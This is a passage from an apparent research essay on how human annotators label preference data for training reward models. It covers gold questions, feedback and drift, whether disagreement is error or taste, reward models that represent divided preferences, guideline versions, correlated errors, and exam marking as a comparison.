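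In the same paper, Liu and colleagues study how to pay annotators based on these checks. A single bonus for passing a threshold gives annotators a reason to work just hard enough to pass, whereas pay that rises steadily with the score rewards every improvement. In their model, checking four times as many items reduces the company's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter when pay rises with the score, but only to slightly under half with a bonus. These are mathematical results that assume a careless annotator answers at random, but one who always picks the longer answer would earn full pay.

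### How people learn the gold questions but not the standard

If a project reuses a few gold questions, annotators may learn to recognise them. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that visible gold questions make this easy, because workers can flag them and warn one another through browser plug-ins. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, partly because it is easier to cheat on a small set.

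It can also happen without cheating. An annotator who learns that the short necklace answer is the preferred one will probably remember it when she sees the pair again. Her score rises, but she may still not know how to judge answers about tents. Unlike the bias that chosen examples can cause, a memorised answer may not affect any other label.

The developer can detect whether an annotator has merely learned the answers to familiar gold questions by keeping some that no annotator has seen. If she scores 95% on familiar gold questions and 70% on new ones of similar difficulty, only the 70% is of much use for estimating the quality of her ordinary work. The developer should therefore stop testing annotators with a gold question once they have been shown its answer, so continuous feedback carries the added expense of replacing those questions.

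### Feedback from experts and from other annotators

Other annotators' answers would be a cheaper source of feedback. *Learning from the Crowd* (Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, 2016) compared the two sources on a task that needed some knowledge. About 240 workers looked at photographs of meals and marked which ingredients contained protein, fat, carbohydrate or fibre. They did five meals without feedback, ten with it and then five without it, so the researchers could measure what workers retained after the feedback stopped.

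| Feedback during the middle ten meals | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| An expert's answers, with explanations | +7.5 |
| Most common verdict of other workers on the answer | −0.2 |
| The same verdict, with the number of workers who gave it | −0.4 |
| Most common answer from other workers | +1.6 |
| Range of other workers' answers, with how common each was | +3.0 |

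Expert feedback clearly helped. Seeing verdicts from other workers didn't, though these were right about 81% of the time (only 63% for nuts). Seeing the range of other workers' answers seemed to help a little, perhaps because most mistakes were omissions and someone else had usually spotted the missing nutrient. That result is uncertain because its p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after correcting for six comparisons.

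Expert feedback raised accuracy by 11.1 points on five ingredients that appeared in every stage of the study, so the gain on the other ingredients must have been smaller. People may have learned facts about particular ingredients, such as that avocado contains fibre, more than they learned how to assess food. Preference annotators rarely need the same fact twice, so they would gain less from such feedback unless the explanations taught them something general.

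The study's results support paying experts to explain a few labels, rather than asking annotators to mark each other's work, when a developer is teaching its own standard. A developer that wants annotators' own opinions shouldn't show them the range of answers until they have finished, because they may move towards the majority.

### Drift as the model improves

Drift is a gradual change in how an annotator or a team applies the same standard. Preference projects are prone to it because the answers being compared change over the course of the project. Anthropic, for example, updated its models about once a week during an early project with crowdworkers. In a project's first month, many pairs may contain one answer with an obvious mistake. A few months later, both answers may usually be correct, so annotators mostly choose between two tones or two lengths.

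Experience can change how annotators label in at least two ways. As they get used to better answers, a flaw that once seemed minor starts to look serious. This has little effect on which answer they prefer, since they judge both more strictly, but it could turn a "slightly better" into a "much better". They also get more practice at judging style, and may start to give it more weight even when accuracy is at stake.

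Agreement between annotators can fall because the annotators have drifted or because the newer pairs are closer and therefore harder to agree on. Repeating old items separates the two explanations. Suppose agreement drops from 78% to 68% over two months, and the developer mixes 100 pairs from the first week into the current work. If annotators still agree on 78% of those, the new pairs are probably just harder.

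The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose an annotator changes her mind on 20 of the 100 old pairs. If she is merely inconsistent, about ten changes should favour the shorter answer and ten the longer one. If 17 of the 20 favour the shorter answer, her standard has almost certainly shifted, because a split at least that lopsided in that direction would happen by chance only about once in 800 tries.

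When an annotator's labels change, the developer has to decide whether the change is a mistake. The annotator may have finally understood the guidelines, in which case her old labels need correcting. The developer's reference labels can also drift, especially if researchers settle hard cases in a chat room, so the developer should relabel a few of them without looking at the old answers.

### What "slightly better" and "much better" are worth

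Giving stronger preferences more weight in training, as NVIDIA tried, makes sense only if they are more dependable. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allow a rough check. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures, assuming that each person has a fixed chance p of choosing the favoured side. Two choices then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the Bradley–Terry formula converts p into a reward gap.

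| Stated strength | Same side after three days | Chance of choosing that side (p) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 0.85 | 1.7 |

On these figures, "much better" represents about twice the gap of "slightly better", whereas NVIDIA's weighting counted it three times as much. But the difference between 59% and 74% has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the two labels could be equally dependable. The researchers still dropped the "slightly better" labels when they tested their models and kept the "much better" ones as a clear signal, although people failed to repeat about a quarter of those.

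Comparing annotators provides a second check. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These disagreements don't prove that either annotator was overconfident, because two people can both be sure of what they like.

None of these checks measures confidence, which is different from strength of preference. To measure it, the developer has to ask a question whose answer it can check. For example, it can ask how likely another trained annotator is to make the same choice, which works even for matters of taste. If an annotator says 90% for 100 pairs and other annotators match her on 70, she is overconfident about agreement by 20 points. The developer could then treat her "90%" as 70% or show her the results.

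Research on forecasting suggests that showing people such results helps. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that in forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training made predictions of world events 6–11% more accurate than those of untrained forecasters.

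A preference project could therefore try one session of confidence training, but annotators would learn little more from ten. The training should use preference pairs, since calibration on general knowledge may not carry over to them. Annotators would still be at a disadvantage compared with forecasters, who eventually find out whether their predictions were right.

### An experiment over three months

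To test whether calibration lasts, a developer could randomly assign new annotators to three groups that all read the same guidelines. One group would get nothing else, another would get a day of practice with expert feedback, and the third would get the same practice plus visible gold questions throughout the work. On the first day, after a month and after three months, everyone would judge new hidden pairs with reference labels fixed in advance. Half of the pairs would resemble the practice material and half would come from unfamiliar subjects. The developer should assign pairs to the three dates at random, so that later tests aren't harder, and compare annotators only with their own earlier scores, so that weaker annotators leaving doesn't look like improvement.

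Suppose annotators given only the guidelines score 70% throughout, while two trained groups, only one of which keeps receiving feedback, both start at 85% on familiar subjects. If the group without further feedback falls to 73% after three months and the other stays at 84%, the developer should spend less on initial training and more on continuing feedback. If both trained groups stay at 85% on familiar subjects but never get above 72% on unfamiliar ones, they have learned to handle particular cases but not the standard behind them. The developer would then do better to widen the range of practice or rewrite the guidelines than to pay for more feedback on the same cases.

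A company that has used gold questions for several months may already have some of this information. It would need to plot each annotator's accuracy over time, counting only the gold questions she had not seen before.

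## Whether disagreement between annotators is error or information

On a gold question, any label that differs from the reference label counts as a mistake. Ordinary preference pairs have no reference label, so if three annotators choose the shorter answer and one chooses the longer, the developer has to decide whether the fourth label is a mistake or a real preference. A developer who considers it a mistake will use the majority label and may retrain the annotator. One who considers it a real preference will record it, because keeping only the majority label would discard information and retraining the annotator might only teach her to hide her opinion.

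### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement is information. They studied pairs on which annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had a significant preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, where weighted kappa was 0.268, and 24% of HelpSteer2, where it was 0.389. (HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so the team counted a gap of two points or more as a significant preference.)

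The researchers read 100 pairs that annotators had disagreed on from each dataset and listed the causes. Three of them then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause to see whether they agreed with one another. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
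| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether the request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether a model can do the task at all | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer | 5% | 4% |
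| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command prompt. Both answers reflect reasonable readings of the prompt, and an annotator's choice depends on what she thinks the user wanted.

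The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when every cause had to match. The samples were also small, so a figure of 24% from 100 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that matters such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 paper on variation in human labels, takes this to mean that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of them. The data don't support that conclusion, because the error category covers mistakes in the answers rather than mistakes by the annotators. The researchers sorted disagreements by looking at the text, which can't show whether an annotator clicked the wrong button. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so a wrong click could easily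 be classified as a disagreement over verbosity. To show that length causes disagreement, someone would have to apply the same sorting to pairs on which annotators agreed and find that fewer of them differ in length.

We also can't tell from the share of divided pairs whether disagreement is error or information. Suppose every pair had a clear winner and each of four annotators independently picked the wrong answer 10% of the time. They would be unanimous on 0.90⁴ + 0.10⁴, or about 66% of pairs, and divided on the other 34%, close to MultiPref's 39%.

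MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 is harder to explain by slips. Two annotators who each slipped 10% of the time would have a kappa of 0.64, and they would have to pick the wrong answer about 24% of the time to bring it down to 0.268. This is only a rough guide, because the published figure also reflects ties and strength of preference. Attentive people are unlikely to be wrong that often when there is a clear winner, so a good deal of the disagreement in MultiPref probably comes from differences in taste, different readings of the task, or indecision.

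### What a majority vote removes

OpenAI's second summarising project provides some evidence for treating disagreement between annotators as error. On comparisons that several annotators had judged, one annotator's label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 77% of the time. Taking a majority should increase agreement with the researchers if annotators make mistakes at random.

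The same pattern would be expected if no annotator made mistakes but 28% of them had the opposite preferences from the researchers. In either case, the majority of three annotators would match the researchers about 81% of the time. The actual rate was lower, perhaps because some comparisons were much harder than others.

In the same project, leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement didn't improve the reward model. If disagreement came mostly from carelessness, leaving them out should have helped, although the loss of data may have cancelled the gain. Labels that annotators had marked as less confident were less useful than the rest, but including them still improved the model.

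An outvoted annotator is sometimes right. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people whose experience matters most for a task may be rare on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote will override them. For example, if only one of four annotators knows that nickel in a cheap necklace can cause a rash, the other three would outvote that person. The paper instead proposes training a model to predict each annotator's label separately, which preserves the disagreement for later use.

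Developers have a practical reason to store every annotator's label, even if they suspect that most dissent is noise. They can still calculate the majority whenever they need it, and they couldn't recover the individual labels if they had stored only the majority.

### What annotators read before they disagree

If carelessness caused most disagreement, annotators who disagreed should have read less than those who agreed. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked how annotators read by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. Agreement was low, at 0.25 on a statistic similar to kappa.

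People who disagreed covered about as much of the text as people who agreed (57% and 58% of the words). They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. This suggests that they found the choice hard more than that they were careless. However, rereading any part of the text was more common among people who agreed, so it may prevent some mistakes. The differences are small, and the study can't separate the effect of reading habits from the difficulty of the pairs.

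Annotators also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially of the answer they rejected. This could produce agreement as easily as disagreement. If the last paragraph of the long necklace answer contains a false claim and no annotator reads that far, they could all agree on the wrong label.

Even a full record of an annotator's reading can leave the meaning of a label unclear. When a user wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties, one annotator rejected an answer that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and chose one that claimed the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The annotator's mouse had lingered on that phrase, so they plainly hadn't missed it, but they may have misunderstood the task or just found the phrase funny.

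### Reward models that can represent a split

A standard reward model has no good way to record that annotators are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority labels from MultiPref and tested it on new pairs. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, 80% where annotators were divided, and 82% where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and some the other. Its confidence was therefore no lower on the most divisive pairs than on the uncontroversial ones. Training on every individual label lowered the three figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, so the model became less confident overall but still didn't distinguish the divisive pairs. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less confident about divided pairs, at 72% compared with 75%.

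Giving both answers the same score predicts an even split, but it doesn't distinguish a pair on which nobody has a preference from one on which half of the annotators strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model predict an average reward and a spread for each answer, so the difference between two rewards varies from one annotator to another. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Suppose the difference follows a bell curve centered on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts about 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% significant preferences for each answer.

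This model predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the standard one (66.4% compared with 66.3% on MultiPref) and was better at identifying divisive pairs. Given one pair with significant preferences on both sides and one on which annotators agreed, it picked out the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. The standard model did so 46% and 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The improvement is useful for studying a whole dataset, but a developer couldn't rely on a 62% success rate to decide how to treat a particular pair.

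As in the model by Khorasani and colleagues, comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the rewards and their spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two rough labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the low one and a 50% chance of exceeding the high one. The 50% chance means that its average quality is 1. The low threshold is then one standard deviation below the average, so the standard deviation is 2.

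Annotators could label each answer as bad, normal or good after comparing the two. In the experiments, other AI models supplied these labels. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to between 78% and 82% for reward models trained on MultiPref, but some of that gain may have come from information the other models added about which answers were good.

Fang and colleagues also compared training on majority labels with training on the share of annotators who chose each answer. With MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels did better on RewardBench (75.9% vs. 71.7%). The model trained on shares did better on PPE-P, a benchmark of people's preferences (59.3% vs. 57.1%), and was less overconfident there. This would make sense if majority voting helps where one answer is clearly better and hurts where tastes differ. But with HelpSteer3-Preference, training on shares was slightly better on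 both benchmarks.

A bell curve has one peak, so it describes two camps of annotators poorly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts the probability of every score on a scale, which allows several peaks. But it treats the scores of the two answers as independent. If half of the annotators would give the long answer 9 and the short one 3, and the other half would do the reverse, the model could learn both peaks for each answer and still predict a tie half of the time, because it would not capture that the annotators who like one answer dislike the other.

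### Sorting disagreements by remedy

A developer cannot use any of these models to work out what to change in the instructions. Sorting disagreements by what would resolve them is more useful for that. The last column of the table applies this method to the necklace pair, assuming that the long answer includes a false claim about silver.

| Source | Typical sign | Remedy | For the necklace pair |
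|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | Annotators imagine different users | Describe the user or the purpose | "The buyer is in the shop and wants to decide now" |
| Unclear guideline | Annotators apply different rules, or read one rule differently | Write a rule and add an example | Decide whether a remark about durability justifies extra length |
| Missed fact | One annotator mentions a mistake that the others don't | Allow time and sources for checking | The long answer claims that sterling silver never tarnishes |
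| Taste | The same people keep to the same sides after all of this | Record how many prefer each answer | Some buyers like six factors to consider, others want one sentence |

(An annotator with no preference needs a tie option, not a remedy.)

Disagreement over a pair can need more than one remedy. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. For example, people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways. It makes sense to describe the user and check the facts before attributing any disagreement to taste.

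Whether a disagreement counts as error or information also depends on what the developer wants. Pradhan and colleagues describe ambiguity as an interaction between an item and the guidelines, so new guidelines can make a clear item ambiguous or an ambiguous item clear. For example, a label for the long necklace answer can be an error under one set of guidelines and an honest report of taste under another.

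*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested whether judges agree more when the user is described to them. Three people judged each pair of answers to vague requests, such as one for a five-day holiday in Switzerland. Some judges were also given details such as the user's budget and interests. Without the details, 66–71% of judgements matched the majority for the pair, depending on which models had written the answers. When judges saw the same answers with the details, 71–75% did. None of the three increases was statistically significant, and the measure is lenient, because three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75%.

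The details helped more when one answer met more of the user's stated needs than the other. Agreement on those pairs was 79–82%. The paper compares this with baseline figures identical to those it reports for language models acting as judges. Against the human baseline, agreement rose by about 11 to 13 points, though such pairs may have been easier to begin with. Judges who had the details also cited style, such as tone or length, less often. A description of the buyer might therefore resolve part of the dispute over the necklace answers, but only if one answer serves that buyer better than the other.

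The wrong remedy for disagreement can waste effort or do harm. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to rate how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was. For each item, they measured individuals' uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. They added context to items that left individuals unsure, and had a group discuss the items that divided people and write new guidelines. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% for words and 26% for comments. Among the most divisive tenth, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for words and 11% for comments. Some of these reductions may be a statistical effect, since items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again.

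When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose by 2% for words and 3.5% for comments. The extra information may have given people who already had a clear view something new to disagree about. In a simulation, choosing the remedy by the type of uncertainty reduced both types of uncertainty on the treated items, but the reduction across all items was not statistically significant.

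### Letting annotators talk

Discussion can reveal why two annotators disagree, and it can correct errors that voting can't. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) had pairs of crowdworkers tell huskies from malamutes, read number plates and transcribe speech. Each worker answered alone, then saw the other's answer and had two minutes to chat before giving a final answer. Discussion significantly reduced errors in all three tasks, compared with people who worked alone and with the same workers' earlier answers.

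Discussion worked better than voting on the dog pictures. When people worked alone, the majority was wrong about roughly 20% of the pictures, however many votes the researchers added. After discussion, the majority was wrong about only 10%. Someone who had noticed the colour of a dog's eyes could explain why it mattered to others who would otherwise have outvoted her.

The workers didn't get better at the task, since they made as many errors on the next pictures they judged alone as people who had never discussed any. In further experiments on the nutrients in meals, workers improved on later meals only when an expert explained the answer after the discussion and the later meals involved the same idea. A follow-up with 494 workers compared expert feedback alone with discussion plus feedback. Later error rates were 22.7% with feedback alone and 27.3% with both, so discussion added no measurable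 benefit and may have made later work worse. A developer should therefore use discussion to resolve particular pairs, and shouldn't expect it to train annotators.

All of these tasks had right answers, and workers earned a bonus for finding them. When two annotators discuss which necklace answer they would rather receive, there may be no error to correct, but one may still give way because the other is more senior, more confident or faster at typing. Ho and Yin warn that groupthink could make discussion harmful in some tasks.

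When annotators agree after a discussion, their agreement alone doesn't show whether they were persuaded or merely deferred. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. They may have pointed out things their colleagues had missed, or they may have settled on whatever the most forceful person preferred.

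A developer can investigate this only if it saves each annotator's label before the annotators discuss the pair. If two annotators disagree on 40 pairs and one switches to the other's label on 34, she is probably deferring, provided that her labels were as accurate as her colleague's on gold questions. The developer should also record the reason for each change. "I hadn't noticed that the response gets the metal wrong" is a good reason to correct a label. If the reason is only "She felt strongly about it", the developer should keep both original labels.

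Disputes about the guidelines should go to whoever maintains them, since two annotators may settle on a private rule that nobody else follows.

### Repeating divided pairs

A developer could find out how much of the disagreement is error by showing divided pairs to the same annotators again. For example, there might be 100 pairs on which three annotators chose the short answer and one chose the long one. If every annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time and each pair has a clear winner, the dissenters will choose the long answer again on about 11 pairs. If they were undecided, they will choose it on about 50. If they prefer detail, they might choose it on 80 or 90.

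The developer should show dissenting annotators the disputed pairs again, with a random half unchanged and the other half accompanied by a description of the user and a note of any factual errors. If dissenters repeat their original choice on 80% of the unchanged pairs but only 30% of the clarified ones, most of the disagreement came from different assumptions or missed facts, and better instructions could remove it. If they repeat it on 80% of both, the disagreement is probably a matter of taste. The developer should not add a new rule about length to the clarified pairs, because an annotator who follows it may still prefer the longer answer.

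Several weeks should pass before annotators label the same items again, so that they don't remember their choices. The developer should also vary the time of day and the position in the session, because someone who was tired both times could make the same mistake twice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that judgements may depend on the annotator's state at that moment.

Having an annotator label the same comparison again can't expose a false belief that they hold each time, so the developer should ask for a reason with each repeated label and check any facts the reason depends on.

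## Where annotation differs from learning

Practice, feedback and worked examples come from education, and most of the evidence for them comes from tasks where somebody already knew the right answer, as a maths teacher does when setting a test. A developer who asks annotators which answer is better may be asking because it doesn't know. Doroudi and colleagues point out that people who post complex tasks online often can't do those tasks themselves, let alone teach others.

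Annotators may also know more than whoever wrote the guidelines. A jeweller knows which alloys irritate the skin, and the author of the guidelines probably doesn't. A pupil who contradicts the answer key is usually wrong, but if a jeweller contradicts the expected answer to a gold question about nickel, the developer should check that answer first.

A teacher wants pupils to remember the lesson after the course ends, whereas a developer needs good labels while the project runs, so a reminder on the screen may work as well as a lasting lesson. Lasting lessons are useful in long projects. Doroudi and colleagues cite an experiment in which tips about particular search features made people more efficient at web searches, and they were still more efficient at similar searches a week later. Training also takes up a smaller share of paid time in a long project. A two-hour course adds 50% to the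 paid time of an annotator who labels for four hours, but only 1% for one who labels for 200.

An annotator paid a fixed sum per item loses money when she spends time studying feedback, whereas a pupil only gains from studying it. Hourly pay removes that penalty but gives the annotator less reason to work quickly.

Teachers have to teach whoever is in the class, while developers can hire other annotators, but that helps only if the annotators are the problem. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, argue that complete guidelines are often too costly to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening workers doesn't fix the inconsistent labels that result. Screening can even lead a project to reject honest work. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) says that when new annotators don't match the gold labels well enough, projects retrain them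 or, preferably, improve the guidelines. Developers can change what counts as a correct answer, and often should, which a teacher whose class fails a test can rarely do.

### Criteria that change during grading

Developers also revise their criteria when nobody has failed a test. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine developers of language-model software as they wrote automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to name up to three well-known entities in a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The developers graded outputs as good or bad while a tool searched for checks that matched their grades.

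Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." They hadn't considered whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike" until they saw outputs that handled hashtags differently.

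Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking rubric as they see more of their students' mistakes. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A grader who did this would do well on a repeat test while applying a standard they no longer believed in.

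Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, had already described a similar effect, "concept evolution", in which a person's idea of a category changes while they label items for it. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average. For six of the nine, a test for changes leaning in one direction was statistically significant, so random slips are an unlikely explanation.

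Kulesza and colleagues' remedy was to let people sort items into groups they named themselves, such as "cat poster", and move, merge or split the groups later. People who could do this revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently. A developer writing preference guidelines could group difficult pairs in the same way. For example, it could put every pair where the choice depends on a remark about durability into one group, and decide what to do with the group after reading twenty pairs.

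Shankar's participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt this, because participants changed their criteria to fit the outputs, and the outputs will change whenever the model does. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are overfitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns looks like an example of this. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) describe students who trained a computer to turn gestures into music. Some of the students adjusted their goals to match what the system could do. A developer who has read a thousand rambling answers may likewise come to think of 200 words as brief. Before adopting a new criterion, the developer should try both the old and the new one on answers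 from a different model.

### Versions of the guidelines

If the developer changes its criteria in the third week, the labels from the first week still follow the old ones. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms in papers on prion disease, annotators at first did not mark "brain" as a body part or "death" as a complication, but the final guideline required them to mark both. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), which marks the outcomes of clinical trials, settled version 1 of its guideline after 132 abstracts. It made three more changes after annotation was finished, then revised its annotations of 500 abstracts to match version 2.

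A preference project should number its guidelines and store the version with every label. A practitioner in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study on annotation for self-driving cars, wanted this "so we know which batch followed which version of the rules". *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) applies version control to records of settled disputes as well. In a preference project, those records would include rulings that researchers give in a chat room.

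When a guideline changes, the developer may not have to redo every label. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that recording the guideline behind each label can limit the cost of relabelling. Under the five-rule guideline for the necklace question, annotators apply the rules in order and record the one that decided the label. Suppose that rule 1 decided 250 of the first 1,000 labels, rule 2 decided 350, rule 3 decided 300, and the other 100 ended as ties under rule 4. The developer then decides that a remark about durability does justify extra length, which changes only rule 3. The 600 labels decided by rules 1 and 2 stand. Annotators redo the other 400, including the ties, because they had tried rule 3 on those pairs before recording a tie. Some annotators will have picked an answer first and a rule afterwards, so the developer should also recheck a sample of the 600.

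Labels that record annotators' own preferences survive a change in the developer's taste, although they don't survive a change in the question.

### The cost of teaching everyone the same thing

A teacher whose thirty pupils share a misconception must correct all thirty, but does not average their answers. Developers often combine several annotators' labels, which works best when the annotators make different mistakes.

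Suppose that annotators score how much better the short necklace answer is, and the developer averages n of these scores. The variance of the error in the average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Here σ² is the variance of one annotator's error, and ρ is the correlation between two annotators' errors on the same item. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, rearranges the formula, which makes it easy to see that the result can never fall below ρσ², however many annotators the developer adds.

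Suppose untrained annotators' errors have a variance of 1 and are independent, so the correlation between them, ρ, is 0. Suppose also that training halves the variance but raises ρ to 0.3, because the annotators all learned from the same trainer and examples.

| Labels averaged | Error variance, untrained | Error variance, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
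| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.185 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.15 |

Training halves the error variance when each pair gets one label but nearly doubles it when each pair gets ten. Trained annotators have the lower variance with up to four labels per pair, and untrained annotators have the lower variance with five or more. Ten trained annotators reduce error variance only as much as 2.7 (10/3.7) independent annotators with the same individual accuracy.

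Kappa would not show the loss, because agreement between annotators would still rise. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

The figures of 0.5 and 0.3 are invented, and real training might do better or worse. The formula assumes that a correct score exists, that every annotator's errors have the same variance, and that every pair of annotators has the same correlation. It describes averages of scores, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

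The most doubtful assumption is that untrained annotators make independent errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists length, formatting and flattery among the biases in preference labels, and annotators don't need to be taught these. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that working conditions such as a tight deadline may shift several annotators' labels together. With ten labels per pair, a correlation of about 0.09 among untrained annotators' errors is enough to cancel their advantage. A modest shared bias is also enough. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) uses average squared error, and on that measure a shared bias of 0.3 towards long answers adds 0.09, whatever the group's size, to the untrained group's 0.10. Training that removed such a bias would be worthwhile even if it made the remaining errors more alike.

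Even with one label per pair, the reward model will learn any mistake that trained annotators share. But a developer that teaches its own standard can argue that it intended much of this shared "error". Annotators who love detail may all choose the short answer, against their own taste, because the guidelines require it. In the example, the trained annotators' variance of 0.5 consists of 0.15 that they share and 0.35 that they don't. If the whole shared part reflects the developer's standard, only the 0.35 counts as error. Averaging ten labels reduces that to 0.035, well below the untrained group's 0.10.

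This is a good answer where annotators extend the developer's judgement, to use Coyne's term. It fails where the developer wants evidence about something other than its own judgement, such as whether sterling silver tarnishes or what most buyers prefer. It also fails when all the annotators misread the standard in the same way, because the developer never intended that reading.

### Essay marking

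Professional essay marking lies between these two cases. Some essays are better than others whatever the exam board thinks, but the board also has its own rules about what earns a mark. Like annotators, examiners do paid work that their employer can check and stop. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) explains that roughly 5% of an examiner's work typically consists of hidden gold questions, each with a "definitive" mark from senior examiners. An examiner whose marks differ from the definitive ones by more than a set tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

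Even with all this, the chance that a candidate receives the definitive grade ranges from 0.96 in one maths qualification to 0.52 in one for English language and literature. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, doesn't treat every departure from the definitive grade as an error in *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019). An essay may fall on the line between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge, making a 7 and an 8 equally correct. Training should narrow the range of plausible marks, but when a candidate asks for a review, the board should not replace one legitimate mark with another. Likewise, when the two responses in a gold question are nearly equal, a preference project could accept "slightly better" for either one and count only "much better" as a failure.

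Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, tested whether the senior examiner's mark should be treated as definitive. Across 724 exam papers, Benton compared how well that mark and the average mark from junior examiners correlated with candidates' results in other exams. One junior's mark correlated noticeably less well than the senior examiner's, and the average of two very slightly less well, but the average of three or more correlated better. With all available juniors, the gain in correlation was under 0.01 in science, maths and languages and close to 0.03 in other subjects, where marking relies more on judgement.

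The juniors had all been trained, but their errors evidently still differed enough for averaging to help. Predicting a candidate's other results is an imperfect test of marking, though. Examiners who are swayed by fluent prose might do it rather well, because examiners in other subjects are swayed by it too. Benton mentions a similar explanation, that juniors respond more to signs of general ability, but calls it fanciful. It deserves more weight, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the juniors share.

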